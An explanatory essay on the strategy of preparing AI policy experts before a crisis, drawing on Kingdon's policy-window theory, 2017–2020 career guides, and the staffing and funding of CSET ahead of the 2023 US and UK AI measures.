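# Preparing AI policy experts before a crisis, and the test of 2023

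## Policy windows and how AI reached governments in 2023

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how societies develop, use and restrain artificial intelligence. Between 2017 and 2020, when few politicians had much reason to think about advanced AI, several founders of the field argued that experts should use that time to build skill, credibility and access to officials, so they could give advice once the subject became urgent. This preparation strategy got its first large trial after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the American president had signed a long executive order on AI and the British government had hosted an international summit on its safety.

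How much the prepared experts contributed to this is a historical question, but their strategy also depends on a theory of how policy changes. Preparing for years makes sense only if governments ignore a subject for long stretches and then act on it quickly, and if people who already have detailed proposals do better in the rush than people who start from nothing. Political scientists have debated these claims for four decades.

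### Kingdon's three streams

Discussions of policy windows usually start with John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which draws on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon thought that noticing problems, developing options and choosing between them happen separately and in any order, and he called these activities streams. He rejected the textbook picture in which a government does them in sequence, asking its officials for options once it notices a problem and then picking the best one.

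The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to fix. There are far more of these than any government can attend to, so a problem needs something to draw attention to it, such as a sharp change in a statistic, bad news about an existing programme or a disaster. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts circulate and revise proposals for years. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable, consistent with the specialists' values and have some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, lobbying and what politicians take to be the national mood.

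A policy window is the short period in which a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide. Policy can change a great deal in that period, but somebody usually has to bring the three together. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They spend time, energy and reputation on a favoured proposal and look for a problem to attach it to. In his words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Some are prominent lobbyists. Others are academics and analysts whom the public never hears of, and the preparation strategy was meant to prepare people for this second role.

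Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention moves from one issue to the next faster than anyone can design a serious policy, so a solution begun after the attention arrives will probably be late. They add that attention to a problem may grow and last only when policymakers know a solution exists. If so, a ready proposal lets its advocates use a policy window and may also help keep it open.

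Most windows still close unused. According to a summary of Kingdon by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, this happens because people feel they have dealt with the issue, because they try to get action and fail, or because the events that opened the window fade. The first reason is a problem for anyone with an ambitious proposal, since a modest measure can satisfy the demand for a larger one. Opponents can also slow the debate until the initial alarm fades and the costs of acting become apparent, as Birkland (2019) describes in a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*.

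Later scholars split the policy window in two. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews this work, including a 2015 model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues. In their model, an agenda window produces a proposal that government takes seriously, and a decision window determines whether it becomes policy. Vetoes, party numbers and bargaining matter much more in the decision window. Øvald's 2024 revision holds that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and that the actual proposal comes later. An expert could therefore do very well in the agenda window and still see little of their work become policy.

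The theory is hard to test, and scholars cite it far more often than they claim to apply it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework's main texts, but only 334 that claimed in their abstracts to apply it. Kingdon based the theory on the American federal system, where a president can raise an issue but still needs Congress to pass a law. Cairney and Zahariadis grant that it looks like a worse fit for Britain, where one party can dominate Parliament, though scholars have often used it there. This suggests that a willing British prime minister supplies most of the politics stream alone, so an expert there has fewer people to persuade.

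### Harm, and attention to a product

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Birkland wanted a measurable definition for *After Disaster*, his study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. The harm must also fall, or potentially fall, on a definable place or community. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full.

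ChatGPT meets part of this definition. It arrived suddenly, and ministers learned of it at about the same time as everyone else. But it killed nobody and damaged no particular place. It qualifies only under the phrase about possible future harm, which would also cover many other products.

It looks more like Kingdon's symbols. His example was the CAT scanner, a hospital imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Officials were already uneasy about costs, and the scanner gave them something specific to point to. Kingdon thought that such symbols reinforce a concern people already have and seldom create one. Birkland would now drop symbols from the definition because they have no clear time and place.

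When harm opens a policy window, an adviser can point to victims and to a failure that can be investigated. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, anyone could ask which rules had failed, and the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A window opened by attention to a product has no such starting point, so people first have to argue over what the problem is. In 2023 the candidates included schoolwork written by chatbots, lost jobs, biased decisions, false statements about real people and human extinction. Each had its own advocates and implied a different policy.

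This is a difference of degree. Disasters also become symbols, as Birkland points out, and people interpret them to suit their cause. Harm doesn't guarantee action either. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings draw intense attention but policy often doesn't change, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own versions of the problem. They also report evidence that policy windows rarely open because of a single event and tend to open after experience accumulates. They acknowledge that when warning signs build up very quickly, as in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the effect on the agenda can resemble that of a sudden disaster. A series of increasingly capable AI products might have a similar effect.

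### The federal agenda before ChatGPT

If symbols mostly reinforce existing concerns, it matters which concerns the American government already had. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides the most systematic account of them for 2016 to 2020. Schiff began with the 66 strategic AI documents from that period on the government's AI.gov site and dropped three, one because it was a near-duplicate and two because they said little about AI. He read the remaining 63, about 2,300 pages in total, and labelled more than 4,100 relevant paragraphs with the problems, solutions, events and groups of people each mentioned. He then reweighted the counts so that a few very long documents would not dominate the results.

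He wanted to know whether policymakers in Washington saw AI in a "traditional" way, as a matter of growth, security and expert management, or in a "transformative" way that put social and ethical aims and public participation first. Ethics came up in nearly all the documents (57, compared with 59 for innovation and 37 for geopolitics), but innovation was the leading theme in 40 and ethics in 12. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. Four kinds of solution made up 53% of those he counted: cooperation (overwhelmingly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training.

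Washington was receptive to experts in general. They appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, often with detailed roles and timetables, while 24 documents contained concrete plans to engage the public. But the documents rarely mentioned the worry that drove many founders of AI governance. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, came up fewer than 63 times, too seldom for Schiff's main list of sixteen problems, which drew 4,689 mentions in total. Warnings from famous figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were also almost absent.

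One person did all the coding, and the documents come mainly from the executive branch. The documents cannot show what members of Congress thought or what experts told officials in private, and private contact was a large part of the strategy. Still, the gap in how the official written agenda was coded is wide enough that a second coder would be unlikely to close it.

Schiff draws directly on Kingdon to explain the weak follow-through on ethics. Some proposals asked for more than American policymakers would accept, and others had no technically feasible form. He advised advocates to turn their concerns into workable measures. The White House had moved in this direction before ChatGPT appeared, publishing its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of voluntary principles, in October 2022. The blueprint recommended testing systems before deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Navigating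 the AI Landscape* (2023), a law firm's summary of federal action. So not every 2023 measure that mentions testing resulted from ChatGPT or from the work of people who had prepared for such a moment.

### Three technical terms

Much of the AI policy of 2023 concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Models lose this label as the technology advances. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it has long since stopped being one.

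Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to produce a model. For language models a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Regulators find the figure attractive because a developer can work it out before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A compute reporting threshold is an amount of training computation above which a developer must report to government. It is a rough instrument, since better methods can get more capability out of the same number of operations.

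A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system or give a novice real help with making a pathogen. Testing for dangerous capabilities like these before a model's release is called pre-deployment testing. A model that succeeds at a task has the capability, but one that fails may have it too, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought it out.

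Officials could do little with the vague fear that AI might one day escape human control, but thresholds and tests let them ask a company for a number or a test report. These proposals had some claim to what Kingdon calls technical feasibility, which Schiff found missing from much of the ethics agenda.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The main events of the window, in order:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
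- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **24 April 2023:** The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, from which the UK AI Safety Institute grew.
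- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, with many leading researchers and executives among its signatories, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- **21 July 2023:** The White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and eight more companies joined on 12 September.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among much else required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.
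- **1–2 November 2023:** The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The list includes no disaster. There were specific complaints, and on 13 July the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, announced an investigation of OpenAI over matters that included false statements about individuals. But the two letters concerned harms that had not happened. The March letter called for a pause, which no government imposed. The May statement named a danger without proposing a remedy. Signé's review uses the term "problem brokers" for people who draw attention to a problem in this way, without promoting a solution, which creates an opening for anyone who has one.

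Both AI companies and independent experts could use the policy window. Khanal and colleagues (2025), cited by Signé, call large technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can promote a problem, offer the remedy and pay for the lobbying. Public alarm was a less dependable influence on policymakers than it may have seemed. In a 2024 study that Signé also summarises, Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention only when the discussion was about economics, not ethics.

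The two countries also differed in who could act. In Washington, nearly everything on the list came from the White House. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer spent the summer and autumn holding private briefings and "insight forums" for senators, and members of both chambers introduced bills. According to the Washington Examiner's *Rise of the chatbot* (2023), Schumer planned to start pushing to pass AI legislation in January 2024. By the end of 2023, the agenda window had opened in Congress, but the main federal measures were still company promises and an executive order.

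## The plan to prepare experts first, as stated from 2017 to 2020

A small group of people set out the preparation strategy piecemeal, in career guides and essays written between 2017 and 2020. They wrote mostly for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. They agreed that experts should prepare early, but disagreed about what those experts should have ready when governments needed them.

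### Research first, then mobilisation

Brundage, in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, gave three reasons to start early: solutions could take a long time to put into practice, people's views and interests would harden as the technology advanced, and nobody could rule out a sudden leap in what AI could do. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks to humanity, and wrote the guide for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The guide was new when Wiblin (2017) interviewed him in June of that year for *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*.

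Brundage wanted people to start preparing early, but he thought research was worth more than lobbying for the time being because there were too few good proposals to lobby for. He expected it to be years before anyone urgently needed people to carry out long-term AI policy, and he didn't know which agency, company or international body would matter. He therefore advised readers to build "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and credentials useful in many jobs, and to stay mobile. He said they should be ready to enter or leave government "during big shifts in power" and should apply for key jobs as soon as these appeared, because so few people had the right background that a newcomer might rise very fast.

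He thought much of the necessary knowledge, such as whom to ask and which ideas had no political chance, existed only in the heads of people doing the work. Jobs on near-term problems, like liability for driverless cars, could therefore serve as an apprenticeship. Mistakes were also less dangerous there than in long-term policy, where an adviser who promoted AI as a way to beat a rival country could help start an arms race, and sensational or shoddy analysis could discredit the whole field.

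Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, made a stronger case for waiting. Flynn had been recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He believed the field was stuck on questions too tangled for ordinary research, such as how an AI arms race might develop and how open AI research should be. He called sorting them out "disentanglement research", and he thought very few people could do it and that most policy work would have to wait until they made progress. He thought nobody knew, for example, whether there should be a national AI laboratory or whether developers should face strict liability for accidents.

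Acting anyway was dangerous because of path dependence, where early choices make it harder to change direction later. People who have just lobbied successfully for a law will struggle to get its opposite passed, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Flynn still recommended funding safety research, committing to develop AI for the common good, and avoiding arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments in fairly neutral countries. Brundage, whom he quotes in an endnote, replied that new projects might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections. That two close colleagues disagreed over a specific proposal rather supports Flynn's view that the field wasn't ready.

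Since most readers couldn't help with disentanglement, Flynn advised them to build skills and get into positions of influence, especially in the American federal government. If research went slowly or AI came quickly, the field might have only "a very narrow window of time" to mobilise a great many talented people. They were to act once the strategic picture had become clear. He said little about what well-placed people should do if politicians took up AI before then. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", which leaves it unclear how much of the argument he has dropped.

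A forum user called klevanoff, in a reply collected in *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*, accepted that ill-judged early action could do lasting damage but thought delay could do as much. "Inaction on the part of AI strategists will not mean an absence of policy," klevanoff wrote. Less careful people would make the proposals, become known for them, and have more influence the next time. Early advisers could also present AI to officials as a safety issue before others presented it as a military one, and they could make their mistakes while the consequences were still small. This objection applies to Flynn's argument because, if early proposals create path dependence, proposals from people who don't wait will create it too.

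Two other commenters on Flynn's post criticised disentanglement itself. One doubted that research would ever make policy goals clear enough, and suggested acting, watching the results and correcting course. Another, who had experience of the medical establishment, said that ten clever altruists who tried to theorise about it from outside would produce nonsense that an insider could dismiss in minutes. Governments and AI companies are complicated in the same way. This commenter still wanted people to take jobs in those institutions, because working there would teach them what a good strategy looked like.

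### The case for a career in Washington

Bowerman (2019), in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, turned the advice about federal jobs into a full argument, with objections. 80,000 Hours now publishes the article as *Working in US AI policy* (2019) and revised it in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out. The main argument is the original one, but some details reflect events between 2019 and the revision, so not every sentence can be read as a forecast from 2019.

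Bowerman expected the American government to be a major influence on advanced AI because of its money, its military and its powers to tax, regulate and break up companies. Elected politicians are generalists, so they rely on specialists to set priorities as well as to carry them out. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours could describe a time when they had done a lot of good, usually by stopping a policy that would have caused unintended harm. The charity could not check these stories. It also divided the discretionary federal budget among about 4,000 political appointees, which gave $425 million a year for each. This figure counts the same money several times, since appointees share control of it with their superiors and staff, and the article treats it as an upper bound.

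Bowerman also estimated that at least 20 senior offices would probably be involved in advanced AI, so the plan needed at least 20 senior people who understood it. If a typical entrant had a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, about 200 people should start. Bowerman considered government a decent career with good options for leaving, even for someone who later switched to another subject.

The objections take up nearly as much space. To make a large difference, a person would have to be in the right office at the right time and know what to do there. AI would have to bring major benefits or harms, and getting countries and companies to cooperate would have to be hard enough to need help but not hopeless. There would also have to be critical junctures, moments when a choice sets the course for a long time. Bowerman thought all of this was unlikely to happen together, and concluded that the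 median person on this path would have little social impact. He recommended it anyway because of its expected value, which weights the size of each possible result by its probability and can be high even when an enormous effect is unlikely.

Several of the obstacles concern timing. Promotion in government is slow, and nobody can predict which office will be relevant, because that depends on disputes over jurisdiction. One remedy is to become somebody whose advice officials seek wherever they work. Critical junctures might never come, or might be too difficult for anyone to influence for the better, just as a well-meaning person in the early industrial revolution would have struggled to improve its long-run course. The article even recommends taking a policy job at a leading AI company over an equally senior one in Washington, partly because moving to government afterwards should be fairly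 easy.

These odds look better for a group than for a person. One entrant with a 10% chance of reaching a senior position will probably fail. If 200 entrants had independent 10% chances, some would almost certainly succeed, though they might not be in the office that ended up with the decision. But the chances are not fully independent. Bowerman warned that serving one party as a political appointee can hurt a person's prospects with the other, so an election can remove many of the prepared people at once.

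### People before plans

The career guides assumed that preparing people was a good use of research money. Dafoe (2020) explained in *AI Governance* why it might be. In his two-stage "asset-decision model", research helps if it first produces assets that later improve an important decision, made by someone such as a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state. These assets can be technical solutions or strategic insights, but also a shared sense of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard.

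Under what Dafoe calls the product model, research is worth funding for its written answers to specific questions. This suits work like the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what the product is for. Dafoe thought the model badly undervalued AI governance research, and estimated that "perhaps ~80%" of the value lay outside the written product. In his own view, which he calls the field-building model, research is valuable mainly because it brings in experts from other disciplines, makes researchers more competent, gives authority to people who think carefully about long-term risks, enlarges the network so that it can absorb newcomers, and trains junior people and places them in jobs.

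Dafoe's 80% is a judgement, not a calculated figure. For technical AI safety he gave the written product a larger share, though still less than half. He expected the product model to become more appropriate in governance as problems became clearer and more urgent and someone had to write down a solution, with the constitution of a new institution as the extreme case. So the estimate applies to a period before officials start asking for text, and on Dafoe's account the 80% should fall once they do. The estimate is also hard to test. Anyone can read a report and find that it is wrong, but researchers can believe for years that their authority is growing before a decision shows whether they have any.

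The papers still mattered. Governments award research grants on scientific merit, even when they justify the spending by the trained people and new firms that result, and Dafoe thought AI governance should work in a similar way.

He applied the model to the international control of AI, which he considered one of the field's most important problems. He thought any attempt to write a blueprint many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much depended on how the technology and world politics developed, but that trying would still teach people things they could use later. In his view, most of the useful early work was helping people become skilled and trusted enough to draw up a plan once somebody needed one.

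Dafoe's historical example was the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined such a weapon in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard see in advance that only global control could prevent an arms race. But the attempts at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on things no one could have planned for in 1913, including bargaining with the Soviet Union over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical details of making bombs, and the rules of the new United Nations. They also depended on individuals. The most serious American proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost wrecked it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, distorted the proposal and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concluded that a field needs experts in many subjects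 who can adapt what they know to the negotiation at hand, and who have trusted access to the people with power "in the room".

The example supports him on access, but it also shows how little access can achieve. Bush and Oppenheimer had more skill and standing than almost any adviser could hope for, and the two powers still never agreed on international control. Groves's case shows that giving an expert access helps only if the expert is right. He had both expertise and access, and Dafoe notes that Groves used his near-monopoly on nuclear information to persuade American leaders, wrongly, that their country would be the only nuclear power for a long time.

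### Ready people or ready proposals

Dafoe's experts would write their plan during the crisis, whereas Richard Ngo had in mind something closer to Kingdon's waiting advocates. *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* is Ngo's write-up of a public debate with Ben Pace about whether policy was a good career for people worried about AI. Ngo predicted that in a few decades AI systems less capable than humans would cause political and economic shocks, perhaps through mass unemployment, security breaches or new weapons. At that point "governments will panic and AI policy advisors will have real influence". He wanted people who had spent decades working out the best interventions to be the obvious choice for those jobs.

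The idea came from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that only a crisis produces real change, and that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Ngo cited the Institute of Economic Affairs as a success. This London think tank developed free-market proposals for years before Margaret Thatcher's government adopted them.

Pace doubted that policy was a good place to look for big successes. He thought small groups did better with unusual, high-risk strategies of their own. He also thought a technical way to make AI safe was unlikely, but that if somebody found one, people would probably implement it well. Ngo thought a solution was likely but would need careful oversight, and he gave roughly even odds of that oversight happening. If Pace is right about this, a prepared adviser has much less to do. Ngo admitted giving his own side more space, and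 Pace said he had thought about policy careers for only 20 to 30 hours.

Friedman's economists had to wait decades, but they had an answer to offer. The founders of AI governance mostly said they had none. Ngo conceded that the movement did not know what its interventions should be, and took this as a reason to do more policy research. He and Dafoe could therefore agree about what to do in the next few years even if they were preparing for different crises.

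An expert without a proposal will probably finish one too late, as Cairney and Zahariadis warn. A proposal finished years ago may not fit the crisis that arrives, which was Dafoe's worry. One compromise is to keep parts ready, such as a legal definition or a way of testing a model, and put them together when officials ask. Dafoe would judge success in 2023 by whether trusted experts helped write the policies, and a follower of Friedman would judge it by whether proposals were in print before ChatGPT.

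### The argument in steps

Put together, the texts give something like this argument:

1. Governments and companies will make decisions about advanced AI that have very long-lasting effects.
2. Many of these decisions will come in a short period that opens with little warning.
3. Nobody can write the right policy in detail years beforehand.
4. Skill, credibility and access take years to build, so people who start when the window opens will be too late.
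5. Decision-makers will turn to people who already have these things, and will act on their advice.
6. The advice will lead to better decisions than they would otherwise have made.
7. The resulting policies will last long enough to affect how advanced AI turns out.

Therefore, people who care about the outcome should spend the quiet years building expertise, credibility and access.

No single author defends all seven. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached these views separately. Brundage thanked Flynn, Dafoe and Bowerman for feedback on his guide, Flynn thanked Brundage and Dafoe for their feedback, and Bowerman thanked the other three.

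Flynn thought the short period in premise 2 was possible, while Ngo predicted it. Bowerman allowed that AI might develop so gradually that there would be no decisive moment. Premise 3 distinguishes Dafoe's view from Friedman's. The strategy still holds without it, because proposals also take years to develop, but more of the effort would go into writing them.

Brundage's advice is in tension with premise 4. Bowerman thought people should start early because promotion is slow, but Brundage thought a shortage of talent might let newcomers rise quickly. If a crisis creates many new jobs and few people qualify for them, a capable latecomer may do nearly as well as somebody who spent ten years preparing.

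Bowerman and Brundage both had doubts about premise 6. Bowerman wrote that he didn't know how far caring about AI's long-term effects would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. Brundage thought well-meaning people could make things worse. The strategy depends on the prepared experts making better decisions as well as starting earlier, and their years in the field are evidence only that they started earlier.

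Premise 7 is about durability, meaning whether a policy or institution keeps its function after the government that made it changes course or leaves. It gets the least attention, although Flynn's case for waiting relies on a very similar premise, since he feared early mistakes because he expected them to last. The harder policies are to reverse, the more harm early mistakes do and the more valuable a well-timed success is. Durability varies with the type of policy. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order unilaterally, while repealing a law takes Congress.

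### An early chance to test it

By March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic already offered a possible test of these claims. MichaelA (2020) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum, *What questions could COVID-19 provide evidence on that would help guide future EA decisions?* He suggested, among other things, checking the theory that a movement can gain influence by placing people in respected positions and keeping good ideas "lying around" until a crisis.

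He proposed checking whether governments had wanted lasting changes that sympathetic, far-sighted civil servants could seize upon, and whether governments or the media had called on research centres such as the Future of Humanity Institute in ways that depended on their years of earlier work. He also wanted to know what had blocked people who almost succeeded, and how likely it was that others could have achieved the same by switching into the work during the crisis.

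That last question matters most because it supplies the comparison needed to judge the strategy. A prepared expert's presence in an important meeting shows that preparation can lead to access. Showing that the preparation was worth it requires estimating what a capable newcomer would have done in the expert's place.

The only reply to MichaelA's suggestion was his own, fifteen minutes later, quoting Flynn and mentioning Ngo as further examples of the idea. Elsewhere in the thread, one participant posted a list of coronavirus research questions and another raised disease surveillance and monetary policy. The lack of other replies is weak evidence about the strategy, since the pandemic was only weeks old in most Western countries and MichaelA expected better answers some months later.

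Even a good answer would have applied only partly to AI. Governments had health agencies and professional epidemiologists long before COVID-19, so an outside expert faced strong competition for officials' attention. AI had fewer established advisers in 2020, but also fewer agencies able to act on expert advice. MichaelA also quoted a 2015 observation by Nick Beckstead, a researcher and grantmaker, that people often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic in support of biosecurity, but that it gave them much less warning about nuclear weapons. A crisis may open a policy window for its own subject but not for others.

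### Multiplying the chances

Bowerman's list of conditions suggests a simple way to see how much the strategy depends on each of them. Write the chance of lasting success as

$$P = w \times e \times d \times l$$

where $w$ is the chance that a window opens in time, $e$ the chance that experts are then in position, $d$ the chance that their advice changes a decision, and $l$ the chance that the decision lasts. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and none of the authors proposed them.

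| Case | Window opens in time | Experts in position | Advice changes a decision | Decision lasts | Lasting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little preparation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.6% |
| Long preparation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14.4% |
| Long preparation, fragile policy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 3.6% |

In the second row, years of work have doubled both the chance of being in position and the chance of changing a decision, so success is four times as likely. In the third row, the work has gone just as well, but the policies are only a quarter as likely to last, which cancels the gain. Someone who measured the strategy by appointments and policies adopted would see no difference between these two rows.

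In the third row, raising the chance that experts are in position from 0.8 to 1 would increase the product by a quarter, while raising the chance that a decision lasts from 0.125 to 0.25 would double it. A field that has already placed its people well should therefore probably spend more of its time winning support from both parties or getting measures into law.

Raising one term can also lower another. Bowerman thinks political appointees probably have the most influence over policy, so placing people in those posts raises the chance that their advice changes a decision. But what appointees do for one president is an obvious target for the next, which lowers the chance that the change lasts. An adviser with less power but friends in both parties might achieve more in the end.

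The model wrongly assigns no value to a policy that lasts two years. Such a policy can train staff, produce useful test results or give other countries something to copy. The model also assumes only one window. In the third row, once a window has opened, the chance of lasting success is $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.125$, or 6%. With three windows and independent chances, it would be $1 - 0.94^3$, or about 17%. Dafoe's emphasis on people looks better if there are several windows, since experts can learn from a failed attempt and try again, while a document written for the first window may be out of date by the second. But the government has to want the experts' help again, and their earlier jobs may count against them if a different party is in power.

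## The institutes, fellowships and officials in place before ChatGPT

By November 2022 the preparation strategy had produced a think tank in Washington, a research centre in Oxford and a new fellowship for people entering American policy. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Its main grants to the three before ChatGPT came out were:

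| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55,000,000 over five years |
| May 2020 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $450,000 |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 over three years |
| December 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 over two years |
| 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2,869,940 |

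These grants total about $107.8 million, and 95% went to CSET, the Washington think tank. The table uses the funder's own figures, which differ a little from other accounts of CSET's funding. An article on CSET's website gives the third grant as $42 million, and the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts the total at $97 million, perhaps by adding $55 million and $42 million and missing the $8 million grant.

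### A think tank of former officials

Georgetown University announced CSET in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Open Philanthropy explained its founding grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to face growing demands for action on AI, and thought the results would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It therefore thought supplying good advice over many years would be more useful than backing any particular policy. Dafoe made a similar argument in 2020 for investing in people before plans. CSET would provide "nonpartisan technical analysis and advice" and prepare its staff, students and affiliates "for key roles within the policy community".

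Open Philanthropy also thought the advice should correct an excessive focus on technological superiority among people in national security. It drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. *Technology Roulette* argued that being ahead of a rival does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system and cannot be found in any one part of it. Danzig gave the First World War as an example. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded race for superiority would make such risks from AI much worse.

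Open Philanthropy had several reservations about the grant to CSET. Useful advice might not yet be possible, because so little was known about advanced AI. CSET might also draw attention to the subject and bring on regulation too early, which Open Philanthropy thought could do harm. The grant depended heavily on the founding director, Jason Matheny, and Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

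The founding team already had considerable credibility. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the CIA, Michael Sulmeyer had directed cyber planning in the defence secretary's office, and Jamie Baker had spent 15 years as a judge on the top military appeals court. Dewey Murdick had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. Of the seven people Open Philanthropy described besides Matheny, only Helen Toner had built her career in AI governance. She had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy, then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI.

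The career guides' plan was for people who worried about advanced AI to become credible in Washington. CSET instead mostly paid people who already had that credibility to study AI. This is much quicker, but it gives less assurance that they will share the founders' concerns when they return to government.

### Matheny, Buchanan and Chhabra

Matheny was an unusual case because he had professional standing and, in Open Philanthropy's judgement, was more alert than most to risks from new technology. Open Philanthropy also believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) lists early jobs at Oxford, the World Bank and Princeton, among others. He then became director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and in 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial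 Intelligence.

Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021, where, according to FedScoop, he held three titles across the National Security Council (NSC) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Murdick took over CSET on an interim basis. The funder had worried about Matheny leaving, but it still made the $38.92 million grant five months later. Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became president of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, in July, so the strategy's best-placed person was out of government when ChatGPT appeared.

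But he had brought in others. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who had published a book on cybersecurity and statecraft in 2017, joined CSET as a faculty fellow at its founding. According to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained, Matheny hired him for the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it each month. CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript of an event at another Washington think tank, describes him as the NSC's director for technology and national security before he became White House special adviser for AI. Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) dates the adviser's post from June 2023 to January 2025. So Buchanan was already working at the White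 House when ChatGPT came out, and he became special adviser for AI half a year later.

The strategy contributed least to Tarun Chhabra's career. ICAS's *Tarun Chhabra*, an entry in a tracker of Biden officials, lists him as a speechwriter for the defence secretary from 2013 to 2015 and as working on President Obama's NSC from 2015 to 2017. He was later a fellow at the Brookings Institution and at CSET, then returned to the NSC as senior director for technology and national security from 2021 to 2025. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026) records that by February 2026 he was head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

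Chhabra would very probably have returned to government in 2021 without CSET, though it may have changed what he knew about AI. He had held an NSC job under the previous Democratic president and knew many of Biden's foreign-policy staff. Matheny was also senior enough before 2019 to be a natural choice for the White House. The case that CSET mattered is stronger for Buchanan. Many professors write books about cybersecurity, but he got his post through a man who had been his director at CSET. He might have got the job another way, perhaps through Georgetown's many other contacts in government. His appointment is also an example of what Dafoe meant by research building a network.

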